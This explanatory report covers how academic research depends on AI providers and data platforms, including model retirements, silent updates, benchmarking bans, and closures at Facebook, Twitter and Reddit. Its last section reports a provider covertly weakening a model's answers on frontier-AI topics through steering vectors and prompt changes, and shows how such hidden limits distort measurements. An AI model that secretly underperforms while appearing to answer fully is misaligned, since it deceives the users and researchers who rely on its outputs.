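# How academic research depends on commercial AI and platform companies: lost data access, changing terms of service and ways to keep research independent

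## What researchers get from AI and platform companies, and who sets the terms

Researchers in many academic fields now work with language models and online data that private companies own. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a response to a user's instruction, called the prompt. These companies are providers, platforms or both. A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sells or gives away access to an AI model it controls. A platform, such as X, Reddit or Facebook, hosts what its users post and controls access to that data. The company decides who gets access, at what price and for how long, and it can usually change those terms without asking the researchers whose projects depend on them.

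### Four kinds of dependence

Sometimes researchers study a company's product itself, so they can't substitute another company's. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two of its models, while another company's model played a user drifting into mania or conspiracy theories.

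In other studies, the model is an instrument that does work research assistants used to do. A sociologist with 50,000 newspaper articles might have a model mark each one as for, against or neutral on immigration. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, had several models sort 2,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types, and calculated what the same job would cost for 170,623. According to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a growing share of empirical social science relies on such labels. A researcher can replace the model, but the new one will label some texts differently, so she has to check its accuracy again.

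Companies may also hold the data researchers need. Studying how a rumour spread through millions of accounts requires the posts themselves, and many academics got these from Twitter until it ended free access in 2023. AI providers also hold records of what people ask their chatbots. According to OpenAI's own analysis, 70% of consumer ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent evaluators have to take such company reports at face value.

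Finally, companies supply money, credits or computing power. A university lab might train its models with credits donated by a cloud provider, then publish a comparison that includes the provider's own model. Losing the credits would hurt the lab's work, and the donation might also influence which questions the lab asks and what it reports.

One project can depend on companies in several of these ways at once. Kirgis and colleagues had human graders score the ChatGPT conversations and then had GPT-5 score them too, so OpenAI supplied both the chatbot being studied and one of the scoring tools.

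### How access works

Most large studies use an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program request data or model answers from a company's servers. Each request carries a key that identifies the account, and companies usually charge for language models by the amount of text sent and received. Researchers can also use the product by hand, as the public does, but the results can differ. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, although OpenAI presents the two as matching. One possible reason is that companies add filters and hidden standing instructions, known as system prompts. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that these additions can damage an experiment if its designer cannot see them.

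Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service, a contract that the company can usually change on its own. The terms include the usage policy, which lists forbidden uses.

AI developers differ in how much of a model they release. Researchers can use a closed model only through its provider's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the weights, or numbers that training produced), keep them and run the model on suitable hardware. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, also comes with its training data and code. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) advises researchers to weigh the risk of losing a model when they design a study, and notes that open models disappear less often than commercial ones. Researchers can keep a model they have downloaded, but many lack the hardware to run it and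 instead rent open-weight models from a hosting company, which can withdraw them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured a group of open models through one commercial host, finishing on 11 June 2026. When he checked again on 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models that his study named.

A model version is one fixed, dated release with an exact identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Providers also offer undated names, or aliases, which they can change to point to newer versions. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the alias deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine providers in their sample offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to.

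Retirement is the date when a provider stops serving a model version. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced an end date, and "shutdown" once the model no longer accepts requests.

### Seven levers

A company can affect a study by setting prices, rate limits and eligibility rules, forbidding certain uses, banning accounts, retiring a service, or changing it without notice. Depending on what the company does and when, researchers may have to stop the study or narrow its question, or the results they already have may lose their value.

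Most funded projects could afford to label text with AI models. Meher put the price of a single pass over 170,623 events at $17 to $85 in February 2026, depending on the model. He estimates that a real project would cost 5 to 20 times as much, because researchers rerun the data many times while they refine the prompt. Each additional model raises the bill, which tempts researchers to test one model when they should test several. Costs are also hard to predict, because input prices for the models he used had changed by a factor of 1.5 to 3 within a year.

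Rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period, mostly just slow research down. Meher needed about 77 minutes to send 2,000 events to five models. He projects 14 hours for some 170,000 events with a single model, though the pace he reports implies about 22. But a monthly cap on how many posts researchers can collect from a platform can make a study impossible, since nobody can follow a rumour from account to account when most of the posts are missing.

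Eligibility rules determine who may use a service. OpenAI reserves some of its security tools for approved users, and since August 2026 it has sorted them into two tiers, according to its *Changelog*. Researchers can also lose eligibility by not using a service, as OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples) shows. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop new fine-tuning for the remaining customers. A lab that ran a pilot in the winter and spent the spring analysing it would have lost access to fine-tuning in July. Laws can also set eligibility. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators approve "vetted researchers", who may then receive non-public platform data.

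Bans on particular uses work largely by deterring researchers. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking, the systematic testing of models against each other. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead prohibit building or aiding competing products, which may or may not cover an academic comparison. A cautious researcher, or her university's lawyers, may settle for a research question that carries no risk.

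Providers can enforce the clause by banning a researcher's account, which can end a study the same day. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this type, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that providers do enforce such clauses, but it was a dispute between rivals and so is weak evidence of the danger to academics. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans.

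When a company retires a model, any study following that model over time has to stop, and no one can repeat a finished one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists among the downsides that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies". The company retires old models because they occupy machines that new ones need. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published after Anthropic retired that model in January 2026, acknowledges the same downside for research. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, but outside researchers cannot use them until the company serves the models again, which it says it hopes to do at some point. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, so labs lose models they trained themselves. In some cases, a customer can arrange dedicated capacity after the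 shutdown date through the sales team.

A silent change is a change in a served model's behaviour that its users are not told about. A study affected by one can still run to the end, but its results will be wrong, or at least describe a mixture of two models. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with results from the same API name two months earlier. In August, harmful behaviour had outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold, but by October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. The API name was an alias that OpenAI could point at a newer version, so the reversal does not show that a fixed version drifted. Even so, two careful teams could have published opposite findings about "ChatGPT-5 through the API" that autumn.

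Detecting such changes takes care, because a model can answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known early comparison, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version twice and got disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Differences between versions must exceed this baseline to count as evidence of drift.

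*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper method. Its monitoring program requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) from each of 189 API endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed. The program flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies were serving. The method works only where an API returns these probabilities, so the counts don't show whether closed or open models change more often.

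A company can also disrupt a research method openly. Many researchers set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero to make repeated runs as similar as possible. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature.

### Research time and product time

Academic work is slow, and most of the delay comes before and after the research itself. US medical researchers whose proposals succeed at the first try wait 8 to 20 months from the application deadline to the award, according to *Timelines & Due Dates* from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a public funder. Ethics approval is quicker. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports a median of 35 days at 45 medical centres in a survey on lower- and middle-income countries, with the middle half between 17 and 66 days.

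Journal review then adds more time. Phillips and Horn (2025), in *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy*, found a median of 198 days from submission to final decision at the 25 journals that disclosed it. The true wait may be longer, since journals choose what to disclose. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* reports a mean of 13 months from submission to publication for 14 published manuscripts in a 2026 trial of a new peer-review model.

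Providers retire models on their own schedules. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews, but it may shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Companies can also revise the promises themselves. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page of autumn 2024 offered at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models, and Anthropic now offers 60 days. OpenAI gave far less notice in March 2023, when it announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex, a model for writing computer code, by that Thursday. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted about a hundred papers that had used Codex. After protests, OpenAI offered to let researchers apply for continued access for a limited period, but it decided who qualified.

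A commercial model may be available for barely longer than a study's funding, ethics approval and peer review take. Eight months for a grant, 35 days for ethics approval and 198 days for peer review add up to about 476 days. GPT-5 is dated 7 August 2025 and goes offline on 11 December 2026, 491 days later, which leaves about two weeks for the research itself. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different fields and ethics review can overlap with the wait for funding. In practice, a researcher proposes a study with one model and carries it out with a successor, which does little harm if any competent model will do. The remaining risk comes after data collection, when a reviewer may ask for another test and the model is no longer available.

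Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, describe this mismatch in the medical literature, where closed commercial models made up 77.7% of the model mentions they counted. Their own audit has the same problem, because they used a version of GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts. OpenAI had announced no end date for that version at the time, but has since set one of 14 January 2027. They used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, and hosts sometimes keep a model longer than its maker does, so it may remain possible to repeat the audit for a while after that date.

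The notice that providers give before retiring a model suits the businesses they mainly have in mind, which can move their software to a newer and usually better model. But if a researcher is comparing this year's answers with last year's, switching models means the two sets are no longer comparable, even if the new model is better.

### What the evidence can show

Case reports can show when a company cut off data access and which projects were affected, but not how common such losses are, and the most publicized cases may not be typical. Surveys can estimate how common the losses are if respondents resemble non-respondents, which is doubtful when researchers who lost access have more reason to reply. Comparing publication counts before and after a cutoff avoids that problem, but the counts are hard to interpret because papers appear a year or two after the work and interest in a topic can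 fade for unrelated reasons.

The best figures on lost AI models come from literature audits, which check what share of published studies used a model that is no longer available. Only rerunning a study can show whether the loss matters, because a result that holds on a successor model didn't depend much on the original. Contracts show what a company could do to a researcher, but evidence of what companies have done comes from lawsuits, and few disputes reach court. It is hard to separate the influence of company funding from companies' habit of funding people who already agree with them. The evidence on laws and public alternatives is clearer, because it includes how many requests for data succeeded and how well the substitutes performed.

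Lost studies are hard to count with any of these methods. These are studies that researchers planned or had under way, and that were then cancelled, stalled or moved to another source because access changed. A project that stops halfway leaves traces in grant reports, ethics files and the memories of doctoral students. One that moves to another source may be published with no sign that the plan changed. A researcher who reads a price list or a clause about benchmarking and picks another topic leaves no record. Surveyors can ask her about it later, but she may not remember it or count it as a loss. In publication counts, her decision appears only as one fewer paper two years later, when many other causes could explain the gap.

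## Case reports: social media platforms that closed their data to researchers

For years Facebook, Twitter and Reddit let outside researchers collect public posts in bulk, mostly for free. Facebook withdrew much of that access in 2018 and Twitter in 2023, and Reddit plans to end its public access in March 2027. Many researchers who lost access to Twitter data planned to move to Reddit, so some of them are about to lose access again.

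### Facebook and CrowdTangle

Until April 2018, any app connected to Facebook's API could read the posts and comments on any page, such as a newspaper's or a political party's. Researchers used the same API as companies that built marketing tools. On 4 April, *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018) announced that apps reading events and groups would lose access that day. Apps reading pages could continue for the time being, but their developers had to apply for approval within 90 days of Facebook reopening its review process. Facebook also removed the ability to search for pages, groups, events and people, as well as members' names from the group posts that apps could read.

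Facebook restricted data access in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and its privacy concerns were well founded. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz built by a Cambridge University researcher. In *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, Schroepfer (2018) estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. He also said that outsiders had been entering phone numbers and email addresses into Facebook's search box to copy public profiles, and that most users' profiles could have been copied this way.

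Neither announcement mentions researchers, and the new rules suited them badly. Facebook wanted to reserve page data for apps "providing useful services to our community", and a group's administrator now had to authorise any app that read the group. Someone studying how an extremist group recruits would have needed permission from the people running it. In July, *A Platform Update* (Archibong, 2018) announced that Facebook was also closing a tool for running test queries, again with effect from the same day, so anyone without their own app could no longer get data that way either.

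Many researchers and journalists relied instead on CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016. It showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram and who had shared them. In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta argued that the tool gave an incomplete picture and pointed researchers to the Meta Content Library, which it had opened the year before.

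Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle, the Content Library, gives approved academics the text of comments and the number of times people viewed a post, neither of which CrowdTangle offered. But applicants must belong to a university or a non-profit research organisation, and an archive at the University of Michigan vets them. Researchers do most of their analysis inside a secure online environment and can't simply download the posts. Commercial newsrooms, which had been among CrowdTangle's heaviest users, don't qualify, so fewer people can check what is happening on Meta's platforms.

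### Twitter

Twitter was much smaller than Facebook, but academics studied it more because its data was easy to get. According to *So Long Twitter, and Thanks for All the Tweets* (Bastos, 2026), the resulting literature was large enough to have its own name, "Twitter studies". Access was at its best from January 2021, when the company opened a free track for academics. Under the terms set out in *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API* (Tornes, 2021), approved researchers could search the full history of public tweets and collect 10 million a month, 20 times the standard allowance. Master's students, doctoral students and academic staff could apply if they had a specific, non-commercial project, but undergraduates, independent researchers and non-profit groups were not eligible.

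*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested a wide variety of search terms and found that Twitter's academic API returned almost every matching tweet. The paper recommended that labs collect tweets when a study needed them rather than keep their own archive, because an archive made it harder to comply with Twitter's rules. This advice was reasonable at the time, but it left the labs that followed it without an archive when access ended.

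Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 2 February 2023 the company announced that free access to its API would end on 9 February, without saying what the paid version would cost. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Musk mentioned $100 a month and said he wanted to stop abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators". Libby Hemphill, who studies social media at the University of Michigan, told Hendrix that researchers could not rewrite their software or raise money in a week. More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals asked Twitter to keep the API free, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

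Twitter then postponed the change several times, and researchers spent nearly two months copying what they could before they learned the price. The company published its new plans on 29 March. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and civil society researchers, wrote the protest letter that followed. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) reprints the letter in full and is the source of most of the 2023 figures below. The table also includes the Decahose, a random 10% of all tweets that Twitter used to sell cheaply to researchers.

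| Plan | Price | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic track, 2021–2023 | Free | 10 million |
| Decahose, until 2023 | About $500 a month (implied by the letter) | About 1 billion |
| Basic plan, March 2023 | $100 a month | 10,000 |
| Largest Enterprise plan, March 2023 | $210,000 a month | About 200 million |
| Pay-per-use, mid-2026 | $0.005 per post | Up to 2 million, for $10,000 |

The Basic plan allowed 10,000 tweets a month, a thousandth of the old academic allowance of 10 million. A researcher following the 535 members of the US Congress could have collected fewer than 19 tweets per member each month. The next plan up in March 2023 was Enterprise, which started at $42,000 a month. Nieman Lab gives the old academic allowance as 100 million tweets, but that is about 1% of all tweets at the time, so it probably describes a free random sample that Twitter also provided. Twitter's own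 figure of 10 million is the right one for the academic track.

The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reports that Twitter promised to look at "new ways to continue serving" academics, but by the end of May it was cutting off users who did not pay. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute were still collecting 10 million tweets a month each until collection stopped abruptly in June. *The Potentially Adverse Impact of Twitter 2.0 on Scientific and Research Communication* (Cohen, 2022) had described the institute's worries about the new ownership in December 2022.

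Botometer, one of the best-known projects that ended, estimated whether a Twitter account was run by a person or a program. Researchers at Indiana University built it, thousands of people used it every day, and Musk had cited it when he complained about the number of bots on Twitter. Its lead developer, Kai-Cheng Yang, warned Hendrix in February that even a low price would destroy a free service like Botometer. By December it was "effectively defunct", Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas said in an interview with CJR, *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023). The interview was about a survey that counted over 100 disrupted projects.

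Botometer also gives some reason to doubt Musk's explanation. According to Yang, many sellers of fake accounts ran them through simulated phones, so they did not need the API. Charging for the API would have stopped some cruder bots, but it also disabled a tool that the public used to spot bots.

Some researchers abandoned the platform. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University told The Verge that she was no longer studying Twitter, which had partly funded her earlier work on political conversation. Others saw a possible benefit. Academics had concentrated on Twitter because its data was convenient, and one researcher told Research Professional News that losing it might push the field to develop tools for other platforms. His lab was working on TikTok, where large studies are harder because the content is video.

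X (called Twitter until July 2023) is now cheaper for small studies. In April 2026 it replaced its flat monthly plans, which cost $200 and $5,000, with payment per post, and 10,000 posts now cost $50, half the 2023 price. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, quotes a description of the intended users that includes hobbyists and people building or testing products but not academics.

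Larger studies remain expensive. X's *How billing works* lists a cap of 2 million posts a month, a fifth of the old academic allowance, and directs anyone who needs more to an Enterprise plan. X also charges again when a customer retrieves the same post on another day. Checking 100,000 posts daily for a month to see which ones disappear would take 3 million reads, which would cost $15,000 at the listed price and exceed the cap. Europe's data access law gives some researchers another route to X's data, at least in principle.

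### Reddit

In the survey Lukito described, Reddit, a collection of forums on a wide range of topics called subreddits, was by far the most popular destination for researchers leaving Twitter. But by the time they answered the survey, Reddit had already taken away the resource that made large historical studies practical.

That resource was Pushshift, a service run by Jason Baumgartner that tried to copy every Reddit post and let others search the copies. CAT4SMR's *Data Capture Field Notes*, written by developers of research software, describes it as a common way to get Reddit data. Reddit's official API was a poor substitute for historical work. It returns at most 1,000 items per listing and cannot search by date, according to Xpoz's *Reddit API Pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that sells an alternative.

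In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge large companies for its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit's conversations were extremely valuable for training chatbots, Fortune (2023) reported. Reddit also complained that supplying data to outside apps cost it "multi-millions of dollars" a year, but said that academics would keep free access, according to Michigan Public (2023). In May Reddit cut off Pushshift. The service later returned for volunteer moderators only, who must certify that they are using it to moderate, according to Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* page.

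Reddit kept its promise in a narrow sense, since academics could still use the official API for free, but many had trouble getting approval for anything larger. Researchers at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, writing in Fast Company Middle East, said that Reddit ignored their request for months, until they found a personal contact at the company. Other applicants made repeated attempts without progress. NodeXL, an analysis tool cited in more than 2,200 academic studies, was left with very little Reddit data. In August 2024 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Reddit that its change was aimed at AI companies but had also limited researchers.

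Reddit responded with a new programme, Reddit for Researchers, which it is building with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports "dozens" of participants, studying subjects such as political discussion and health information. But according to notes by Bruns (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, the researcher Ari Stillman said at a conference in October 2025 that the programme had failed to materialise. Both accounts may be accurate, because a trial with a few dozen places would be invisible to almost everyone outside it who works with Reddit data.

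Meanwhile, Reddit was closing the remaining open routes to its data. In late 2025 it began to require manual approval for every new API user, Xpoz says, and in May 2026 it blocked a simple way of reading public pages in machine-readable form without an account. On 5 August 2026 it said it would gradually restrict new requests but continue to support limited public access. Eight weeks later it announced that public access would end completely. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit stopped accepting new requests on 31 October. From 12 January 2027 it will start removing users who have not registered or responded to its messages, and in March it will remove the rest.

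A researcher who wants to start a Reddit study in December 2026 can no longer apply for the public API. According to Rijo, existing users can either sign a paid agreement or move to Reddit's own Developer Platform. That platform runs apps inside Reddit and, according to Xpoz, does not support Python, which many researchers use to write their data collection software. Reddit for Researchers might replace the lost access if it grows well beyond its trial.

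Third-party archives will keep some historical research going. Arctic Shift, a free archive, covers Reddit from 2005 onwards, though users can search the text of only one subreddit at a time. Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit* describes Queensland University of Technology's collection of Australian subreddits, which has 6.7 million posts and more than 131 million comments. The collection's operators last updated it in 2026. These archives are more useful for studying the past than the present, because their operators may find it much harder to add new posts after March.

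### Posts as training data for AI

Reddit is the clearest case of a company closing its data because of AI. Before 2023, anyone could read its posts for free, and companies used them to train language models without paying. Reddit then began to sell licences. Signal Census, a site about web data collection, puts Reddit's agreement with Google at $60 million a year, and Tech for Dev estimates that the Google and OpenAI agreements together brought in about $130 million in 2024. Both sources are secondary, and the second figure is rough.

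Free access for researchers threatens this income if AI companies can get the same posts through it. Reddit has some evidence that they look for such routes. In August 2025 it said it had caught AI companies copying its posts from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves web pages. It then decided to block the archive from saving anything except Reddit's home page (Willison, 2025, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*). Historians and journalists lost a public record because of how AI companies had used it. Reddit gave a similar reason for ending its RSS feeds on 13 November 2026. These feeds let software follow new posts without an account, and Reddit said that for most users "there is no replacement".

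This argument is a better reason to check who is using the data than to shut researchers out. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, accepted in 2023 that AI companies were exploiting Reddit's data for profit, but thought researchers and students should still have free and easy access. Reddit could vet academics, as Meta does. But vetting costs money and generates no revenue, which may explain why Reddit's programme for researchers has grown so slowly.

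Licensing is probably not Reddit's only motive, either. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (ykevinzhang, 2026, *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*). If Google still pays $60 million a year for its licence, that is $15 million a quarter, less than 2% of Reddit's revenue. Reddit's shares fell 29% the day after it published those results, because Google's AI answers were sending it fewer visitors. Huffman told the news site Axios that Reddit was restricting access to improve the site for users, strengthen its advertising business and stop bots taking its data. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds only two of these reasons believable. If advertising matters this much, Reddit would have reason to keep its posts behind a login even if every AI company paid for them.

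Many other websites have restricted access too. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains whose text AI developers use for training. It examined each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages, which pages to avoid. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Crawlers can ignore these rules, so the figures measure how much text websites have asked them not to take. Rules that bar all crawlers also apply to academics, who are more likely than some companies to comply.

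There is less evidence that AI explains the other closures. Facebook restricted its API years before chatbots made posts valuable, and in February 2023 Musk gave bots as the reason for X's closure. X does now have an interest in selling both data and AI, since it gives customers who buy its data up to 20% of their spending back in credits for models from xAI, an AI company under common ownership with X.

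### How much time researchers had

| Closure | Announced | Access ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook events and groups | 4 April 2018 | 4 April 2018 | None |
| Twitter free access | 2 February 2023 | Due 9 February; in practice spring to June | One week, then repeated delays |
| Pushshift | Reddit announced new API terms in April 2023 | May 2023 | Weeks at most |
| CrowdTangle | March 2024 | 14 August 2024 | Five months |
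| Reddit public API | 30 September 2026 | March 2027 | Five to six months |

Companies have given more notice in the recent cases, but even six months is short for academic work. Peer review alone can take longer, as Phillips and Horn found at health policy journals, so a researcher who submitted a Reddit study on the day of the September announcement could lose access before the reviewers asked for more data. Notice also helps less when the terms keep changing. Twitter's users had almost two months between the first announcement and the price list, but they could not apply for a grant to cover the price until Twitter published it.

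Meta closed CrowdTangle knowing that researchers relied on it, and offered them a replacement. Facebook, Twitter and Reddit restricted their APIs to limit other groups, such as app developers, bot makers or AI companies, and researchers lost access because they used the same APIs. Promises to treat researchers separately came later or reached few of them. Researchers will therefore probably be affected again when a platform changes its API for commercial reasons, even if the platform does not object to research.

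The cases are much weaker evidence of how many researchers lost their work, and the people in them were unusually prominent or well connected. Reporters quoted the developer of a tool with thousands of daily users and the director of a university institute, and the Cornell lab got an answer from Reddit because it knew someone there.

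## Case reports: AI models withdrawn or limited while researchers were using them

AI providers have also cut off or restricted researchers, often with only hours or days of warning. OpenAI withdrew a popular model in March 2023. In June 2026, Anthropic secretly weakened a new model's answers to certain requests, then switched the model off on the US government's orders. In November 2026, users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools reported that safety checks were blocking work they had been doing for weeks.

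### Codex, March 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its code-writing model, on 23 March. Codex was a version of GPT-3 that had been free to use since 2021. OpenAI had never released the model's weights, so nobody else could keep it running.

The estimate that about a hundred papers depended on Codex comes from *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, which counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. The estimate is rough because the search missed papers that appeared elsewhere or were still in draft, and may have included some that mentioned Codex without using it.

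OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) suggests that the newer model was probably better at coding, while critics replied that it was worse in some settings. For anyone checking a published result, it mattered more that the models were different than which one was better, because a failed repeat run on GPT-3.5 Turbo could mean either that the original finding was wrong or that the two models behaved differently. Switching didn't solve the problem for long either, because at that time OpenAI kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months.

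Protests led OpenAI to offer researchers continued access to Codex, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not realised how much people liked the model. OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or when the extended access would end.

Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI spokesperson, pointed out that Codex had always been a free, limited trial with tight rate limits. That is a fair response to a business that had built a product on Codex, but less so to academics, who have small budgets and good reason to choose a free tool.

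### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding security flaws. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for risky topics. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

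Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced ones, differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage from the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less capably, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed three ways of doing this:

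- changing the prompt before the model processed it
- adding a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction
- attaching a small set of extra trained weights, a technique known as parameter-efficient fine-tuning

The limits applied to subjects such as AI chip design and systems for training a model across many machines. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outsiders had no practical way to check this estimate while the limits were hidden.

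Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argues that technical limits also work against developers who ignore the terms. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes Chinese labs as the main target, although the loudest complaints came from Western researchers.

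The company hid the limits so that it could release the model sooner. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes in full a statement in which the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests and interfere with fewer innocent users. But secrecy was probably least effective against the labs Anthropic had in mind. A well-funded rival that had read the system card could compare how several companies' models answered the same question, which a doctoral student with one subscription was much less likely to do.

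Many AI researchers were furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at AI2, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why Anthropic told users when it restricted questions about biology or hacking, but not when it restricted questions about AI, the field in which it competes. Because of this inconsistency, the measure looked to him more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than a safety policy. He also wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own work.

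Jeremy Howard, who runs the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected to the limits themselves. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies.

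Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep competitors from using its model to build their own, even if some of those reasons were commercial. But he considered hiding the limits a serious mistake.

By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and announced that it would replace the hidden limits with visible ones. In the company's apps, requests that its classifiers flag as frontier model development now go to the most recent Opus model, and the user sees the switch. Through the API, Fable 5 returns a refusal with a reason, unless the customer has chosen to have another model answer automatically. Anthropic warned that the new classifiers might block a larger number of harmless requests.

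The change resolved the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection, since Anthropic can still use the model for work that it blocks for other users. Lambert praised the speed of the reversal but did not think it fully restored trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### Why a hidden limit harms an experiment more than a refusal

When a model refuses a question, the researcher can see that data is missing, so she can report the gap, drop the question from the comparison or try another model. But a hidden limit produces an answer that looks like any other, so she records it as the best the model can do.

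Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 programming tasks, 40 of them about distributed training, which means training AI systems across many machines. The model can solve 80% of each kind, but a hidden limit cuts its success on the distributed training tasks to 40%. It then solves 144 tasks, and she publishes a score of 72%. She might also wrongly report that the model is weak at distributed training. If the model had openly refused those 40 tasks, she would have reported 80% on the other 160 and listed the 40 as blocked.

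The usual precautions against unreliable measurements don't help much here. Repeating the tasks gives the same low score, because the limit applies each time. Recording the exact model version doesn't reveal the limit, since the version hasn't changed. A program that monitors a model with one fixed, harmless prompt would miss a limit that affects only certain topics.

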